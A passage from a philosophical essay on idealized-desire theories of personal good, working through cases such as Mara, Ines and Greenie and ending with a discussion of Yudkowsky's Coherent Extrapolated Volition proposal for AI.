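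The philosophers Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius also start from what people already care about, but they ask what a government may do when it tries to make people's lives go better. They argue that a government that respects persons may not assume any theory of well-being, even a subjectivist one. It should promote pleasure for citizens who think pleasure makes their lives go well, and excellence for those who agree with Aristotle. It should go by these "personal welfare values", not mere preferences. A smoker may want a cigarette without thinking that smoking does anything for his life, so setting that preference aside is only a small correction, made by his own standards.

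An AI that manages Mara's savings is in something like a government's position, because it has to act on her behalf, not just judge what is good for her. Haybron and Tiberius would have it keep paying the congregation. But their account is about how to treat people respectfully, and a policy might fully respect someone's values and still leave her badly off.

### Mr. R. and the ventilator

Doctors face a more urgent version of this problem when a patient refuses treatment. *Internal and External Paternalism* (Ben-Moshe, 2023) describes Mr. R., who is paralysed from the neck down and dependent on a ventilator after a riding accident. A few days after the accident, with his mind clear, he asks the doctors to disconnect the ventilator. Two years earlier, he had imagined just such an accident and told his wife that she and the children mattered most to him and that he would never prefer death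 to life, whatever his condition. An intern thinks the doctors should refuse for now, because the shock has cut Mr. R. off from the values he has long lived by.

Ben-Moshe contrasts this with a doctor who gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness because society thinks the patient's religion is mistaken. That doctor imposes other people's values, while the intern appeals to Mr. R.'s own. The intern could appeal to his true self, for which the evidence is mostly in his past, or to his ideal self, the person he would be with more imagination or more consistent values. Ben-Moshe allows only these two "very modest" improvements to the present self.

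A patient may still ask why he should resent his ideal self's values any less than a stranger's. Ben-Moshe answers that it matters whether and how he could come to recognize that self's authority. The doctors' interference is easier to justify if Mr. R. could do so by deliberating from what he now thinks, but not if he could do so only through a blow on the head with a hammer or a conversion that bypasses his reason. This recognizability condition is looser than Rosati's second requirement, that a person care now, when calm and sober, about what her idealized self would want. Mr. R. could meet Ben-Moshe's condition even if he does not yet care.

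"Could" needs a limit, or a doctor might insist forever that the patient would agree if he thought a little longer. Ben-Moshe says that if Mr. R. discusses the matter over a long period and still prefers to die, his doctors should concede that this may be what he really values. In the meantime they may delay his request, but they mustn't damage his ability to think it over. They should also keep explaining to people who can hold them to account why they believe he could change his mind, since doctors can easily mistake their own values for those of the patient's better self.

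Ben-Moshe's appeal to consistency invites that mistake. In one of his examples, a Jehovah's Witness insists that he most values obeying God, even if he dies for it, and also that he most values seeing his daughter graduate next spring. Ben-Moshe thinks this contradiction is a reason to question whether the man's refusal of blood is fully autonomous. But the man could become consistent by giving up the graduation, and a hospital is likely to notice only that he could do so by accepting blood.

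The condition works for Mara up to a point. If her AI came to believe she would stop donating after more thought, it could give her the reasons, wait, and continue the donations if she remained unconvinced. But, as with Williams's test, the AI would still have to tell deliberation from conversion, and years of argument with people who have left the faith might be either.

### Wanting little

A defender of full information will object that stopping corrections at any of these points looks arbitrary. We told Mara about the treasurer because she was mistaken, and people can be just as mistaken about what they care about most. Loeb's intuition that better information improves our motives applies to a core as well.

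Noggle can answer part of this. He corrects Mara's wants so that they serve her core commitments, and that reason no longer applies when the corrections reach the core, so his line can be in the right place even if it is blurred. But his answer won't satisfy anyone who thinks that a core commitment can itself be a mistake. Suppose a man has spent thirty years on a feud with the family that he believes killed his brother, and has brought up his sons to continue it. His belief has every mark of the core, since he has built his life around it, but the family didn't do it. He has made an error of fact, like the petrol, and would presumably want to know. Noggle might say that the man's love for his brother lies deeper than the feud, which is probably true, but then somebody has to decide which parts of the core outrank the others. The recognizability condition does better here, because an honest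 witness and an afternoon's conversation might be enough to change his mind.

The most serious objection concerns people whose circumstances have narrowed what they want. Ines grew up in a house where girls left school at ten and learned that a good woman asks for nothing. At forty-five she can't read and has no money of her own. She wants a dry roof, healthy children and a husband who doesn't shout, and she mostly has them. She knows that a nearby school offers free evening classes for women, but she says they are for other people. Philosophers and economists call wants like hers adaptive preferences, because people have scaled them down to what they can get. Jon Elster compared people with such preferences to the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

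Ordinary optimal conditions don't help Ines, since she is calm and already knows about the classes. On Murphy's theory she is doing rather well. The theory even seems to imply that a sister who had the same life but longed to read would be worse off, and so that the parents who taught Ines not to long for it benefited her. Murphy can point to other things she wants. If she would like to know what her son writes from the city, reading lessons would be good for her. But this works only if her upbringing has left her with a desire that the lessons would satisfy. A government that followed Haybron and Tiberius would ask Ines what makes her life go well, and she might answer that keeping a quiet house does.

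Noggle could regard Ines's modesty as part of her core and still think that, by moral or aesthetic standards, she would lead a better life if she wanted more. But the problem with her upbringing seems to be that it was bad for her, not that it made her less admirable. His account of the self gives him a better reply. He thinks the desires for self-esteem and achievement are probably built into everyone, so Ines would have a conflict in her core, as Randy does. But Ines, unlike Randy, doesn't feel her conflict, and a theorist who is allowed to appeal to conflicts that people don't feel could also tell Mara that her humility before God frustrates a need for self-esteem.

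The full-information theorist has a simpler answer. Ines-Plus knows what it is like to read a son's letter, to earn money and to refuse a husband something, and she would want Ines to have these things. Most people would probably side with Ines-Plus. But her verdict isn't certain, because Railton's advisor considers what she would want if she were in Ines's actual place, where the husband may punish her for going to the classes and a new longing may bring only misery. Ines-Plus might therefore want Ines to go on wanting little.

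Ines may also already know everything that matters. She may picture the classroom perfectly well and still feel that it isn't for her. To remove that feeling, the theorist has to give the advisor something like a different childhood, and Ines can then ask why she should listen to a woman raised by other parents. Noggle quotes Mark Johnston, who thought that a person could hear the ideal observer's opinion and reply "So what?" without contempt for reason. Beaulieu's answer, that people already have ideals of who they would like to become, is least useful to someone who learned early not to have such ideals.

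Under Ben-Moshe's condition, someone would at least talk to Ines. Over a year of conversations, perhaps with women from the classes, she might come to think that no one had ever really asked her what she wanted. Or she might listen politely and say no. Ben-Moshe would then advise considering that she means it, even though her parents taught her to refuse such offers.

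## Why idealize, and who chooses the procedure

Noggle, Ben-Moshe and the full-information theorists all correct what Ines wants, though they disagree about how far to go. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch challenges subjectivists to justify such corrections. Subjectivists hold that a thing is good for a person because she has the right sort of desire for it. If her desires make things good for her, it isn't obvious why anyone should correct them first.

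### Nothing for the watch to match

Enoch grants, for the sake of argument, that idealizing gives the right answers about cases. He asks what justifies a subjectivist in idealizing, and Sobel describes four answers that Enoch considers on the subjectivist's behalf.

One answer to why we idealize, which Enoch calls the natural answer, is that we inform Mara to make her more reliable, just as we charge a watch's battery. A subjectivist can't use this answer. On the constitutive use, Mara's informed judgment settles the matter, so it has no independent answer to match, just as a watch would have no independent time to match if its display settled the time.

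The subjectivist could say instead that idealizing is justified simply because it fits our judgments about cases. Enoch replies that a clever theorist could construct many theories that fit those judgments, so a good one needs something else in its favour. He and several other critics, including Arthur Ripstein and Elijah Millgram, suspect that subjectivists begin with the conviction that petrol is bad for the man and then adjust his desires to match. Similarly, someone who thinks that jokes are funny because people laugh at them might decide to count only the laughter of people with a good sense of humour. His theory would then give better results, but he would have to explain how he identifies those people without already knowing which jokes are funny.

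Lewis also answered that we already trust our wants more when we have fully imagined what we want. Enoch accepts this observation but explains it differently. He thinks ordinary people believe that some things simply are valuable, and try to imagine an option fully because they expect this to help them see its value. Even if they are wrong that such value exists, their habit supports the epistemic use of an informed self, since they treat her as a reliable guide to what is valuable.

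The subjectivist can still give a revisionary answer, agreeing that ordinary people believe in independent value but holding that they are mistaken, and offering a replacement that keeps as much of their practice as it can, including their respect for informed judgment. Enoch admits that his arguments don't apply to a theorist who does this. This is a large concession because, as Sobel points out, Lewis, Brandt, Williams and Railton all offered their theories in roughly this spirit. But people respected informed judgment because they thought it revealed independent value. Once they stop thinking so, they need another reason to keep respecting it, and the fact that they always have is a weak one.

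Colour might give the subjectivist a better model. Even if being red is nothing more than looking red to people, we can ignore how a tomato looks under a blue lamp without believing in a redness beyond all appearances. So we can say whose responses count, and when, without an independent fact for the responses to match. Enoch could answer that we chose daylight and healthy eyes as the conditions for colour because most people see in those conditions most of the time. Nobody has ever been fully informed, so the analogy helps Rosati, who asks what a calm and sober person cares about, more than it helps Railton.

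### A fair tasting

Sobel thinks that Enoch overlooked the best answer, which is "right on the surface". He also doubts that anyone rigged these theories. Critics constantly complain that nobody could know what a fully informed person would want, so a theorist who wanted to guarantee certain answers would have chosen a strange way to do it. (This is less convincing for the easy cases, since everyone knows what the man would want if he knew about the petrol, and the easy cases are the ones that persuade people to idealize.)

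His own answer starts from ice cream. Suppose we want to find out which flavour someone likes best. We have her rinse her mouth between spoonfuls, make sure she is equally hungry for each one, and vary the order so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't spoil whichever flavour comes first. Whoever designs this test needn't have any idea which flavour will win, and can run it without seeing the results. Every precaution is meant to let her find out what each flavour is really like.

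Ripstein argued that choosing between idealizations requires looking at their results, and so requires an independent standard of what people should want. The tasting seems to be a counterexample, at least for tastes, because we can see that she should rinse her mouth without first deciding which flavour she ought to prefer.

Sobel applies this to lives. There is already a fact about what it would be like for the woman to be married to her high school sweetheart, and it isn't a fact about value. Informing her makes her picture of the marriage match that fact more closely. What she then wants doesn't have to match anything, so a subjectivist can still say that it determines what is good for her. The watch analogy fails because it treats her picture and her desire as one instrument.

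A subjectivist also has a reason to care whether the picture is accurate. The woman who longs for this marriage is longing for something she has imagined, and the real marriage is different. Sobel doesn't deny that she wants to marry him. He says that her desire isn't responsive to what the marriage is actually like, and that this is what people mean when they say afterwards that they didn't "really" want a thing. His proposal comes to this:

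A person's desire for something has authority if and only if they would still have that desire with a complete and accurate understanding of what the thing would be like.

### Whose desires subjectivists should have wanted

Enoch also argues that the reasons people have for becoming subjectivists favour actual desires from the start. Railton wanted a person's good to engage that person, and Williams wanted reasons to be capable of explaining what people do. Both concerns are about real people. Enoch concludes that if a theory of actual desires gave the right answers, no subjectivist would idealize. He concedes that much depends on this argument, because if the concerns were neutral between actual and informed desires, better answers would be reason enough for a subjectivist to idealize.

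Sobel argues that a person can be connected to her good without actually desiring it. Someone who has never tried butter pecan ice cream but would love it has no reason to regard it as foreign to her. A parent who says "try it, you might like it" is appealing to the child's own tastes. Visitors ask local people where to eat, and it would be odd for a visitor to refuse to ask because the desires she formed after hearing the answer would not be her own. A theorist who counts every actual desire must also count the addict's craving, which the addict hates. Counting everything people want is therefore a poor way to describe a good from which they aren't alienated.

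These examples are convincing, but they all concern small matters. Sobel says that people are typically not alienated from the desires they would have if they knew more, but Rosati's objection concerned the people who are. The visitor trusts the local people because she expects to recognise the pleasure of a good dinner, whereas Mara has no such expectation about the woman with twenty years of reading.

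Enoch's challenge also applies to theorists who idealize very little. Donald Hubin counts only intrinsic desires, meaning desires for things for their own sake, together with the facts about how to satisfy them. He can handle the petrol case without correcting any desire, since the man wanted gin all along. Noggle counts the desires that belong to a person's core. Enoch asks both of them why some actual desires count and others don't, which he regards as the same question he put to Railton. Murphy, who gives weight even to desires that rest on false beliefs, comes closest to the theory that Enoch thinks subjectivists should have wanted.

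The reply's weak point is that it needs what Sidgwick called a "perfect forecast", emotional as well as intellectual. Sobel says that an idealization loses this rationale to the extent that it can't provide one, and in 1994 he had argued that nothing could. He illustrates the difficulty with first kisses, which nobody can compare by having them all. In 2009 he doesn't withdraw that objection, but he claims to have answered Enoch and still thinks informed-desire accounts are the most plausible available.

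A partial forecast is still useful. A woman who has lived with her sweetheart for a year knows much better what he is like than she did at school, so her desire is closer to being a desire for him. That is enough for anyone who wants advice, but a definition needs either a perfect forecast or a reason to stop at some imperfect one.

### Improvements beyond information

The tasting example justifies giving a person experience and a vivid imagination as well as facts, since both help her see what an option is like. It justifies calming her down when anger or panic distorts what she pictures. But theorists have also wanted to make people more consistent, more sympathetic or stronger-willed, or to remove desires they are ashamed of. Those changes can alter what a person wants even if she already pictured her options accurately.

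Suppose a climber's hand is trapped under a boulder and he will die unless he cuts it off. He knows what both outcomes involve, but he can't make himself want to use the knife. If he could step back from his fear, he would want himself to use it. Or suppose a woman enjoys seeing a colleague fail and wishes she didn't. She isn't mistaken about the colleague or about her pleasure. Most people would consult the climber's calmer self and disregard the woman's malice, even though neither person lacks information.

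The malice also raises a problem for Lewis, whose test was what a person would want to want. Sobel notes that Michael Smith made a complaint like Enoch's against Lewis. If the theorist can appeal only to desires, it is hard to say why a desire about one's desires should override a stronger desire about something else. The woman's wish to be rid of her malice, for example, may be weaker than the malice.

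Making someone's preferences consistent can also require a choice that information doesn't settle. A traveller who prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York may know all three cities well. A swindler could sell her a series of exchanges, each for a small fee, until she is back where she started and poorer. That gives her a reason to change one of her preferences, but she could not work out which one by learning more about the cities. An organiser who chose for her would be shaping her preferences rather than helping her discover them, like a host who trains his guests to dislike sweetness and then announces that they prefer the sorbet.

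Sobel mentions another rationale that might stretch further. In Hume's picture of the mind, reason finds out what is true, and desires are neither true nor false. A person whose desires formed in the light of all the facts would then be as rational as desires allow, and a theorist might add consistency as part of being rational. But Hallvard Lillehammer objects that this rationale uses the idea of how a person ought to think, which many subjectivists hoped to explain without assuming any such standards. It doesn't describe what subjectivists were doing, either. Williams asked only that a person have no false beliefs, and Lewis only that she imagine accurately, though both presumably thought that a person who knows more truths is more rational. (Williams had a reason of his own, which was that every rational deliberator already has a general interest in being correctly informed. Sobel rejects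 it.)

Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, argues that idealization can play very different roles in a subjectivist theory, and that critics and defenders alike have failed to notice this. Like Sobel, he holds that subjectivism itself requires the theorist to idealize a person's pro-attitudes (desires and other favourable attitudes). But he rejects full information as the model for this idealization, which most subjectivists accept.

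His point about roles helps with the cases above. A theorist who informs the woman about her marriage gives her an accurate picture of an option, while one who settles the traveller's circle or silences the malice decides between conflicting attitudes. Sobel's tasting justifies giving people an accurate picture of their options but has no bearing on deciding between their attitudes. An instruction such as "what she would want if she knew more and thought better" combines the two tasks.

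### Choosing the procedure

Sorting out conflicting attitudes is most of the work when the subject is somebody like Mara. The general view at stake is idealizing subjectivism:

X is valuable for A if and only if, and because, A would have the right attitude towards X after idealization.

The word "because" makes this a constitutive use of the idealized self and not an epistemic one.

The view would be easy to apply to a robot whose only goal, making paperclips, was written in one place in its program. We could give the robot any amount of knowledge and speed and check that the goal stayed the same. But we wouldn't need to idealize it to find out what it values, because we could read the program. People's values aren't stored separately in this way. Mara's beliefs, loyalties, habits and hopes are mixed together, and the procedure has to derive an answer from the mixture. Many procedures would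 produce one, including the brick operation, so the subjectivist has to say which procedure counts. She can base that choice on something outside Mara's attitudes, on the attitudes Mara has now, or on the attitudes Mara would have once idealized.

Full information is the obvious candidate outside Mara's attitudes. One argument for it doesn't depend on forecasts. If there are no independent facts about value, a person who knows everything has all she can learn from the world, and the rest is up to her. But that leaves a lot up to her. Suppose that a fully informed Mara is still torn between loyalty to her congregation and a wish to spend more on her own children. If knowing a few of the facts couldn't settle what she should want for its own sake, knowing the others won't help.

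So the procedure needs further rules, and facts about the world don't determine what they should be. Philosophers often recommend adjusting general principles and reactions to particular cases until they reach reflective equilibrium, where the two fit together. But someone has to decide how much a simple principle should count against a strong reaction. Scientists prefer simple theories, perhaps because the truth is often simple, but that reason doesn't apply where there is no truth to find. It is equally hard to say why we should consult Mara when she is calm rather than passionate, or what standard we would use to call her values biased. A designer who adds empathy to the list presumably thinks empathy is good, and so puts one of his own values into a procedure meant to discover hers.

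The natural remedy is to let Mara choose, so that the procedure for her is the one she now trusts. This fits the spirit of subjectivism, as does Yudkowsky's proposal to some extent, since it would take into account who people want to be.

But Mara may not trust any one procedure. On some evenings she thinks that prayer is how a person finds out what matters, and on others she thinks it is argument. Telling her to use the best method doesn't help, because she has no settled way to decide which method is best. A more hopeful subjectivist might say that Mara is already following a plan for working out her values, though she can't state it, and that idealization only carries the plan to its end. If we forced her to choose a procedure, she would choose one. But her choice might depend on the weather or the last book she read, so it would be weak evidence that she has a plan.

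Even a settled preference for one procedure could be a mistake. Suppose Mara approves of making all her convictions consistent, then learns that this would require giving up her conviction that she owes more to her own children than to strangers. She might conclude that the procedure was flawed rather than accept the result. But if her approval gives the procedure its authority, she can't have been wrong to approve, and her opinions about method override everything else she cares about. Other people would choose procedures that never let them learn anything unwelcome. The man who has spent thirty years on a feud might prefer one that doesn't examine his brother's murder, and we want to tell him that he wouldn't choose it if he knew better.

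The remaining option is that the right procedure is the one Mara would choose once idealized. This is circular until someone says how to idealize her for that choice. We could require only that she approve of the procedure after going through it, but that is far too easy to satisfy. If a surgeon gave her a passion for paperclips, she would approve of the operation, because she would believe it had shown her how much paperclips matter.

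We could also check the procedure as it runs. Suppose ten copies of Mara think for a thousand years, and take a step only if ten more copies, after a thousand years each, agree that it is sound. There is no reason to choose ten copies over a hundred, or a thousand years over a million, and the checkers' own steps might be wrong. This hardly matters for practical purposes, since Mara only needs a procedure better than her own unaided judgment. But if the procedure defines what is good for her, then what is good for her depends partly on an arbitrary stopping point.

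### Waiting for an answer

All of this would be harmless if the procedures gave the same advice. Perhaps it makes little difference to the result which books Mara reads first or how many copies check the reasoning. Even if the advice often differs, very few procedures would have her spend her savings on bricks, so a subjectivist can still say that buying them would be a mistake.

Deferring to an idealized self whether or not the procedures agree is reasonable for someone who hardly knows what she values, but not for Mara. One could argue that she gains by deferring if the procedures agree and loses nothing if they don't, since then no outcome is better than any other. But if they don't agree, her faith is as good as any of their conclusions, and she would be giving up something she would have fought for in exchange for a conclusion that depends on the order of the books.

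Another problem would remain even if there were agreement. Suppose that Mara adopts the rule that she should do whatever she would do if she were fully informed, and then becomes fully informed. Under the rule, she should now do whatever she would do in her present position, but what she would do is try to follow the rule. This can repeat forever, because the rule never allows her simply to decide. The view leaves her passive in the sense that she treats her values as facts that some better version of herself will report, and once she is that better version, she has nobody to ask.

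If that is right, Mara must sometimes choose without trying to match any standard, and her choice partly makes her someone with the values she chooses. This position is closer to existentialism than to the idea of an expert who knows what is good for her. Suppose every procedure led to the same cruel Mara. On the full theory, cruelty would then be what Mara really values. On the existentialist version, she has learned an alarming fact about what she would become, and she can refuse to become it. Her idealized selves are then only advisors, and she decides how much to defer to each.

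It is a relief to be able to reject the cruel Mara, but this freedom weakens the main attraction of idealizing, which was that it explained how a person can be wrong about her own good. The man with the petrol is still wrong, because he wants gin. But Ines could choose to be a woman who asks for nothing, and if such choices create values, she cannot have chosen wrongly. A defender of this view also has to explain how a choice not guided by any standard differs from picking one of two identical tins off a shelf. It feels different because we care about the result, but that only shows that we take the choice seriously.

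### Greenie's ideal selves

Even if everyone agreed on a procedure that gave a person full information and made her desires coherent, she might still end up with many ideal selves. For example, a woman called Greenie might want health, friends and interesting work, and above all want to protect the environment. One coherent and informed Greenie is a conservationist on a tropical island. Others are a marine biologist, a climate scientist in New York and an investor in green technology in Brussels. Another blows up coal-fired power stations, and she finds the planning absorbing, loves her comrades and has never had such a sense of purpose.

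Someone who believes in independent values can rule out the saboteur by appealing to reasons against killing and destroying that don't depend on what Greenie wants. A subjectivist can't if Greenie's own desires lead her to become the saboteur. Sharon Street calls people with repellent but perfectly consistent values "ideally coherent eccentrics", and one of Greenie's possible selves may be such a person. On this argument, subjectivism leaves Greenie with more options than the rival view does, although it is often said to make choices more determinate because a person can compare the strengths of her desires.

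Idealization removes some options, as when a child who wants to be a pirate drops the idea after learning about scurvy. But it also adds options. Someone who has never heard of kiwi fruit, or never thought of joining the local Morris dancers, may have reason to try them because she would love them if she did. It adds still more if an ideal self may sacrifice one of Greenie's desires to satisfy the others much better, as the investor might ruin her health and save several forests.

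If a single ideal Greenie understands the appeal of all these lives and finds them equally attractive, her advice doesn't help. There might instead be several ideal Greenies. The problem then resembles "too many voices", except that these voices all come from idealizing Greenie at one moment. The conservationist is horrified by the saboteur, who despises her for being so comfortable.

Preferring the simplest or most elegant set of values doesn't help a subjectivist break the tie. If elegance is part of being ideal, every ideal Greenie already has it, and if it isn't, the theorist has brought in a value from outside. Preferring the ideal self most like the actual one is more appealing, but it isn't clear whether to measure the likeness by how many of Greenie's desires survive, how strong they are or how long she has had them. One could also object that the actual Greenie was only the starting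 point, and that we idealized her because we didn't trust her. Noggle would reject this objection, since he thinks her core desires have authority and only her other desires are open to correction.

### Voters and trustees

One solution is to let the ideal Greenies vote, as the delegates did in Mara's parliament. In a scoring method called the Borda count, each voter ranks the options. With five options, the top one gets four points, the next gets three, and so on down to zero. This method produces a winner more often than pairwise votes do, but not always. The three delegates whose pairwise votes on Mara's donations formed a cycle would give the congregation, the hospital and the children a total of three points each, so they would tie.

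With more voters, extreme options will probably do badly, because many ideal Greenies rank them last. If the careers lay on a line from mild to drastic, and every voter preferred careers closer to her favorite, the middle voter's favorite would beat each of the others in a two-way vote. But careers needn't lie on a line, and a subjectivist has no obvious reason to care how drastic they are.

The more serious objection is that the actual Greenie could never work out the result, and might not care if she were told it. The winning career may have won because one voter liked the salary, another the laboratory and a third the chance to undermine the industry from inside, and she need not share any of these reasons. A theory that began by connecting a person's good with what moves her would then let her good be decided by a vote she takes no part in.

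The alternative gives her the only vote:

A should do what her chosen ideal self would want her to do. Her chosen ideal self is the one she would pick if she were aware of all her possible ideal selves.

Greenie appoints one of her ideal selves as a trustee, who uses her own judgment on Greenie's behalf, rather than as a delegate, who carries out instructions. From then on, that self's judgment determines what Greenie has reason to do, and she can't escape a demand simply by switching to another self. If she appoints the biologist in spring, then by autumn her ideal selves are improved versions of a woman who has made that commitment and spent money on it. Switching is then reasonable only if one of them would recommend it with all that taken into account. People already do something similar when they choose a role model, or turn down a promotion because they dislike the person it would make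 them.

The obvious objection is that this returns authority to the person we thought too ignorant to have it. A fair reply is that Greenie's ignorance doesn't disqualify her from choosing. We idealized her because of her false beliefs and muddled desires, and none of the candidates has any, so none of them would advise her to drink petrol. She is like a patient who knows no medicine and chooses between several excellent doctors.

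But she can still be ignorant about the candidates. Suppose Greenie appoints the saboteur because she pictures night-time raids and devoted friends, but not the years in hiding. The saboteur knows about those years and still finds the life worthwhile, so her advice contains no error. Greenie's reason for appointing her, however, rests on the same error the woman made about her high school sweetheart. On Sobel's account, Greenie isn't really drawn to that self as it is.

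To prevent this, the theory supposes that Greenie is aware of all her ideal selves, which its defender admits is impossible. If she knows only their names, she will choose badly. If she understands each life well enough to compare them, she is no longer the ordinary Greenie but the advisor who had to know thousands of lives from the inside, and the doubts about that advisor apply to her.

Ines's case shows that a lack of accurate information isn't the whole problem either. Some of her ideal selves can read and earn money, while others, with the same facts, have built a coherent life around asking for little. Nobody has deceived her about any of them, but she would probably appoint one who asks for little, for the same reason that she doesn't go to the evening classes. The theory also assumes that there is a definite fact about whom a person would appoint, but Mara might choose differently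 after a funeral than after a quarrel with the treasurer.

So the reply answers the crudest form of the objection, and the trusteeship theory is more convincing about who should decide than about what is good for the person. We let patients choose between treatments although their doctors know more, and we think this is right even when they choose badly. But if choosing a treatment made it good, patients could never choose badly. Mara could accept the more modest version of the theory, which is only about who should decide. She could ask to hear from several better-informed Maras, including one who kept her faith and one who lost it, and decide for herself which to follow.

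## How AI proposals idealize the person

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), Yudkowsky proposes that an AI estimate what people would want under better conditions and act on the estimate. People would not interview their better-informed selves. He thinks the AI would hurt people by arguing with them on those selves' behalf, or even by displaying its reasoning, because they would start asking it for philosophies that they ought to invent for themselves. He would rather it "shut up and help". Because the people affected would not hear the AI's reasons, the choice of the better conditions matters a great deal.

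### Fred and the diamond

Yudkowsky introduces the idea with Fred, who must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred guesses box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition. As in the petrol example, Fred lacks one fact. A Fred who knew it would be so similar to the actual Fred that we say "Fred wants box B" without noticing that we have imagined another version of him.

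Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer whose people have never heard of computers, and asks what Fred would want the code of a very powerful AI to look like. Fred would need years of education before he could answer. He would have to learn new skills, settle moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask, and give up many of his people's beliefs. Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would recognise the man he became, and expects that a slightly different education would lead Fred to write a different AI. But some of Fred's present wishes already apply. For example, he wouldn't want a machine to cover the solar system with paperclips, even though he has never seen one.

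Yudkowsky calls the procedure that takes a model of Fred and produces a statement of his volition the "dynamic". He warns that calling a dynamic "volition-extrapolating" does not guarantee that it extrapolates volition. Someone could give that name to a procedure that imagined Fred replaced by a potted plant and interpreted the waving of the leaves.

### The four clauses

Yudkowsky sums up CEV as what we would wish if we "knew more" and "thought faster", if we were closer to the people we wish we were, and if we had done more of our growing up together. He thinks of these as upgrades to an actual mind, such as inserting new knowledge, having the person think for a year, or seeing what her opinions were after another fifty years of growing up. The AI would estimate the results by modeling each mind in as much detail as it needed, without performing the upgrades on anyone.

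The clause "knew more" covers Fred's boxes and Mara's treasurer, but it sets no limit on how much more. A Mara who knew more would also know the scholarship on her scriptures and the history of her congregation, so even the clause that seems safest includes much of what worried her.

"Thought faster" covers a person who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who would see a much simpler way after another week's thought. The extra week would change her plan but not her wish for the banana. But Yudkowsky extends the phrase to thinking smarter, with more neurons and more computing power, so it also covers galaxy Joe.

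The third clause changes what a person wants. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. The AI looks inside Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and made up the rest. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, and that this hope would grow stronger over the years. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at what he had planned. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

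Sobel's ice cream tasting couldn't justify this, because Fred may picture the murder with perfect accuracy. Yudkowsky justifies it by Fred's own wish to be different, much as Beaulieu answered Rosati by appealing to ideals that people already have. Beaulieu's answer gave little help to people with narrow ideals, and the clause has the same weakness. If Ines wishes that she minded even less about the evening classes, making her more the person she wished she were would make her more resigned. For Mara, the clauses may conflict. If she wishes she had fewer doubts, the third clause would strengthen her faith while the first exposed it to decades of criticism, and the outcome would depend on how the programmers combined them.

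The last clause requires the extrapolated person to develop among other people. Yudkowsky doesn't want to know what someone would conclude after making all her decisions "alone in a padded cell". People influence one another, and he hopes that some of this influence makes them nicer. He would let the extrapolation ignore influences that people would rather not follow, such as the most appealing trash television. Rosati and Noggle discuss how one person might change, but under this clause, how Mara changes depends on how everyone else does. An extrapolated humanity would shape her, and her congregation would be a tiny part of it.

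Yudkowsky adds that the wishes should be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". Before working out what Fred wants from an AI, the dynamic would check whether Fred wants a given desire to count. This answers the question of who chooses the procedure, but Yudkowsky sees that the answer could be circular. You can't ask what definition of the made-up word "flongy" you would choose if you were flongier, he says, but you can ask what definition of wisdom you would choose if you knew more and thought faster. You can then ask what definition a person who was wise in that sense would choose, and repeat this until the answers stop changing.

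The circle disappears because the programmers put knowledge and speed first. Yudkowsky admits that different reasonable starting points might lead to different end points, each best by its own standard. As a designer, he can accept this provided any of them would be a good place to live. A philosopher who wanted the end point to define Mara's good could not accept it, because she would then have several different goods.

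### Distance, spread and muddle

Yudkowsky proposes three rough measures of how far an AI should trust an extrapolation. He calls them ad hoc and expected to replace them.

Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the volition to the actual person, and how firm the steps leading to it were. A volition is at a short distance if she would readily agree once someone explained it, as Mara would about the treasurer. It is at a medium distance if she would need long education and argument before it became obvious in retrospect, as with Fred's change of heart about Steve. At a long distance, she finds the volition incomprehensible rather than outrageous or annoying, as Joe found the mirrored machines.

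Spread measures unpredictability. A person may be certain to want a banana tomorrow, or there may be a 30% chance that she will, depending on factors that are random or that nobody can compute. Muddle measures self-contradiction. Her volition about bananas is muddled if she wouldn't want the banana once she had it but would complain indignantly if she didn't get it.

Yudkowsky's notion of spread gives him a way to respond to Velleman's objection that there may be no single fact about what an altered person would want. The AI would calculate the range of things she might want, and where the range was wide it would leave her options open and wait for her to decide. His notion of distance is less helpful with the altruist whom a novel would turn into an egoist. After reading it, she would find egoism obvious in retrospect, so an extrapolation that makes her an egoist counts as medium-distance,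 like the one that cures Fred of his hatred, unless the AI can tell that the steps in her case were not firm.

Yudkowsky wants greater distance, spread and muddle to limit what the AI may do much faster than what it may prevent. Suppose there is an 80% probability that our very distant future selves would attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If everything becomes too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should leave the question pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down in an orderly way, rather than guess.

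This caution is sensible, and it would protect Mara from a distant self who wanted her savings turned into mirrored machines. It is harder to apply to her donations. If the extrapolated Mara has lost her faith, she might say "stop giving them money", which sounds like a veto, or "spend it on your children", which sounds like an instruction, though both would have nearly the same effect on the congregation. The asymmetry works only once someone has decided which course of action counts as leaving things as they are.

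Before finishing the essay, Yudkowsky came to see these rules as features of a good future rather than of the AI's starting procedure, because a rule that demands compromise is hard to remove by compromise. On this revised view, the starting procedure would first work out what people would want to replace it with, which might be a better way of extrapolating wishes or something else.

Yudkowsky also sets a much stricter limit for human beings. In his view, a person who wants to help a friend, Fred, shouldn't extrapolate further than Fred would readily agree with, and if Fred says that he has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". His reasons are that people are bad at such predictions and too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. He thinks different precautions apply to an AI, but these reasons concern human helpers, and the programmers who write the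 dynamic are human helpers too.

### Many people and one judge

CEV combines the extrapolated wishes of everyone alive, and the AI acts only where they agree. A strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a muddled, minor preference of 60%, so this is not a majority vote. Yudkowsky also considers letting each person's extrapolated wishes govern only that person's life, which is closer to what philosophers mean by a person's good. He rejects this as a starting point, but not as a final arrangement, because a collective procedure could decide to give everyone an individual one, while individual procedures could never jointly fix a mistake in the rules for how they interact.

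An extrapolated majority might treat a minority badly. Yudkowsky calls it a real possibility that 80% of humanity would vote to disenfranchise the rest. He still refuses to include a bill of rights. He says he would get at least three wrong if he wrote ten, and he regards choosing rights on humanity's behalf as a way of taking over the world.

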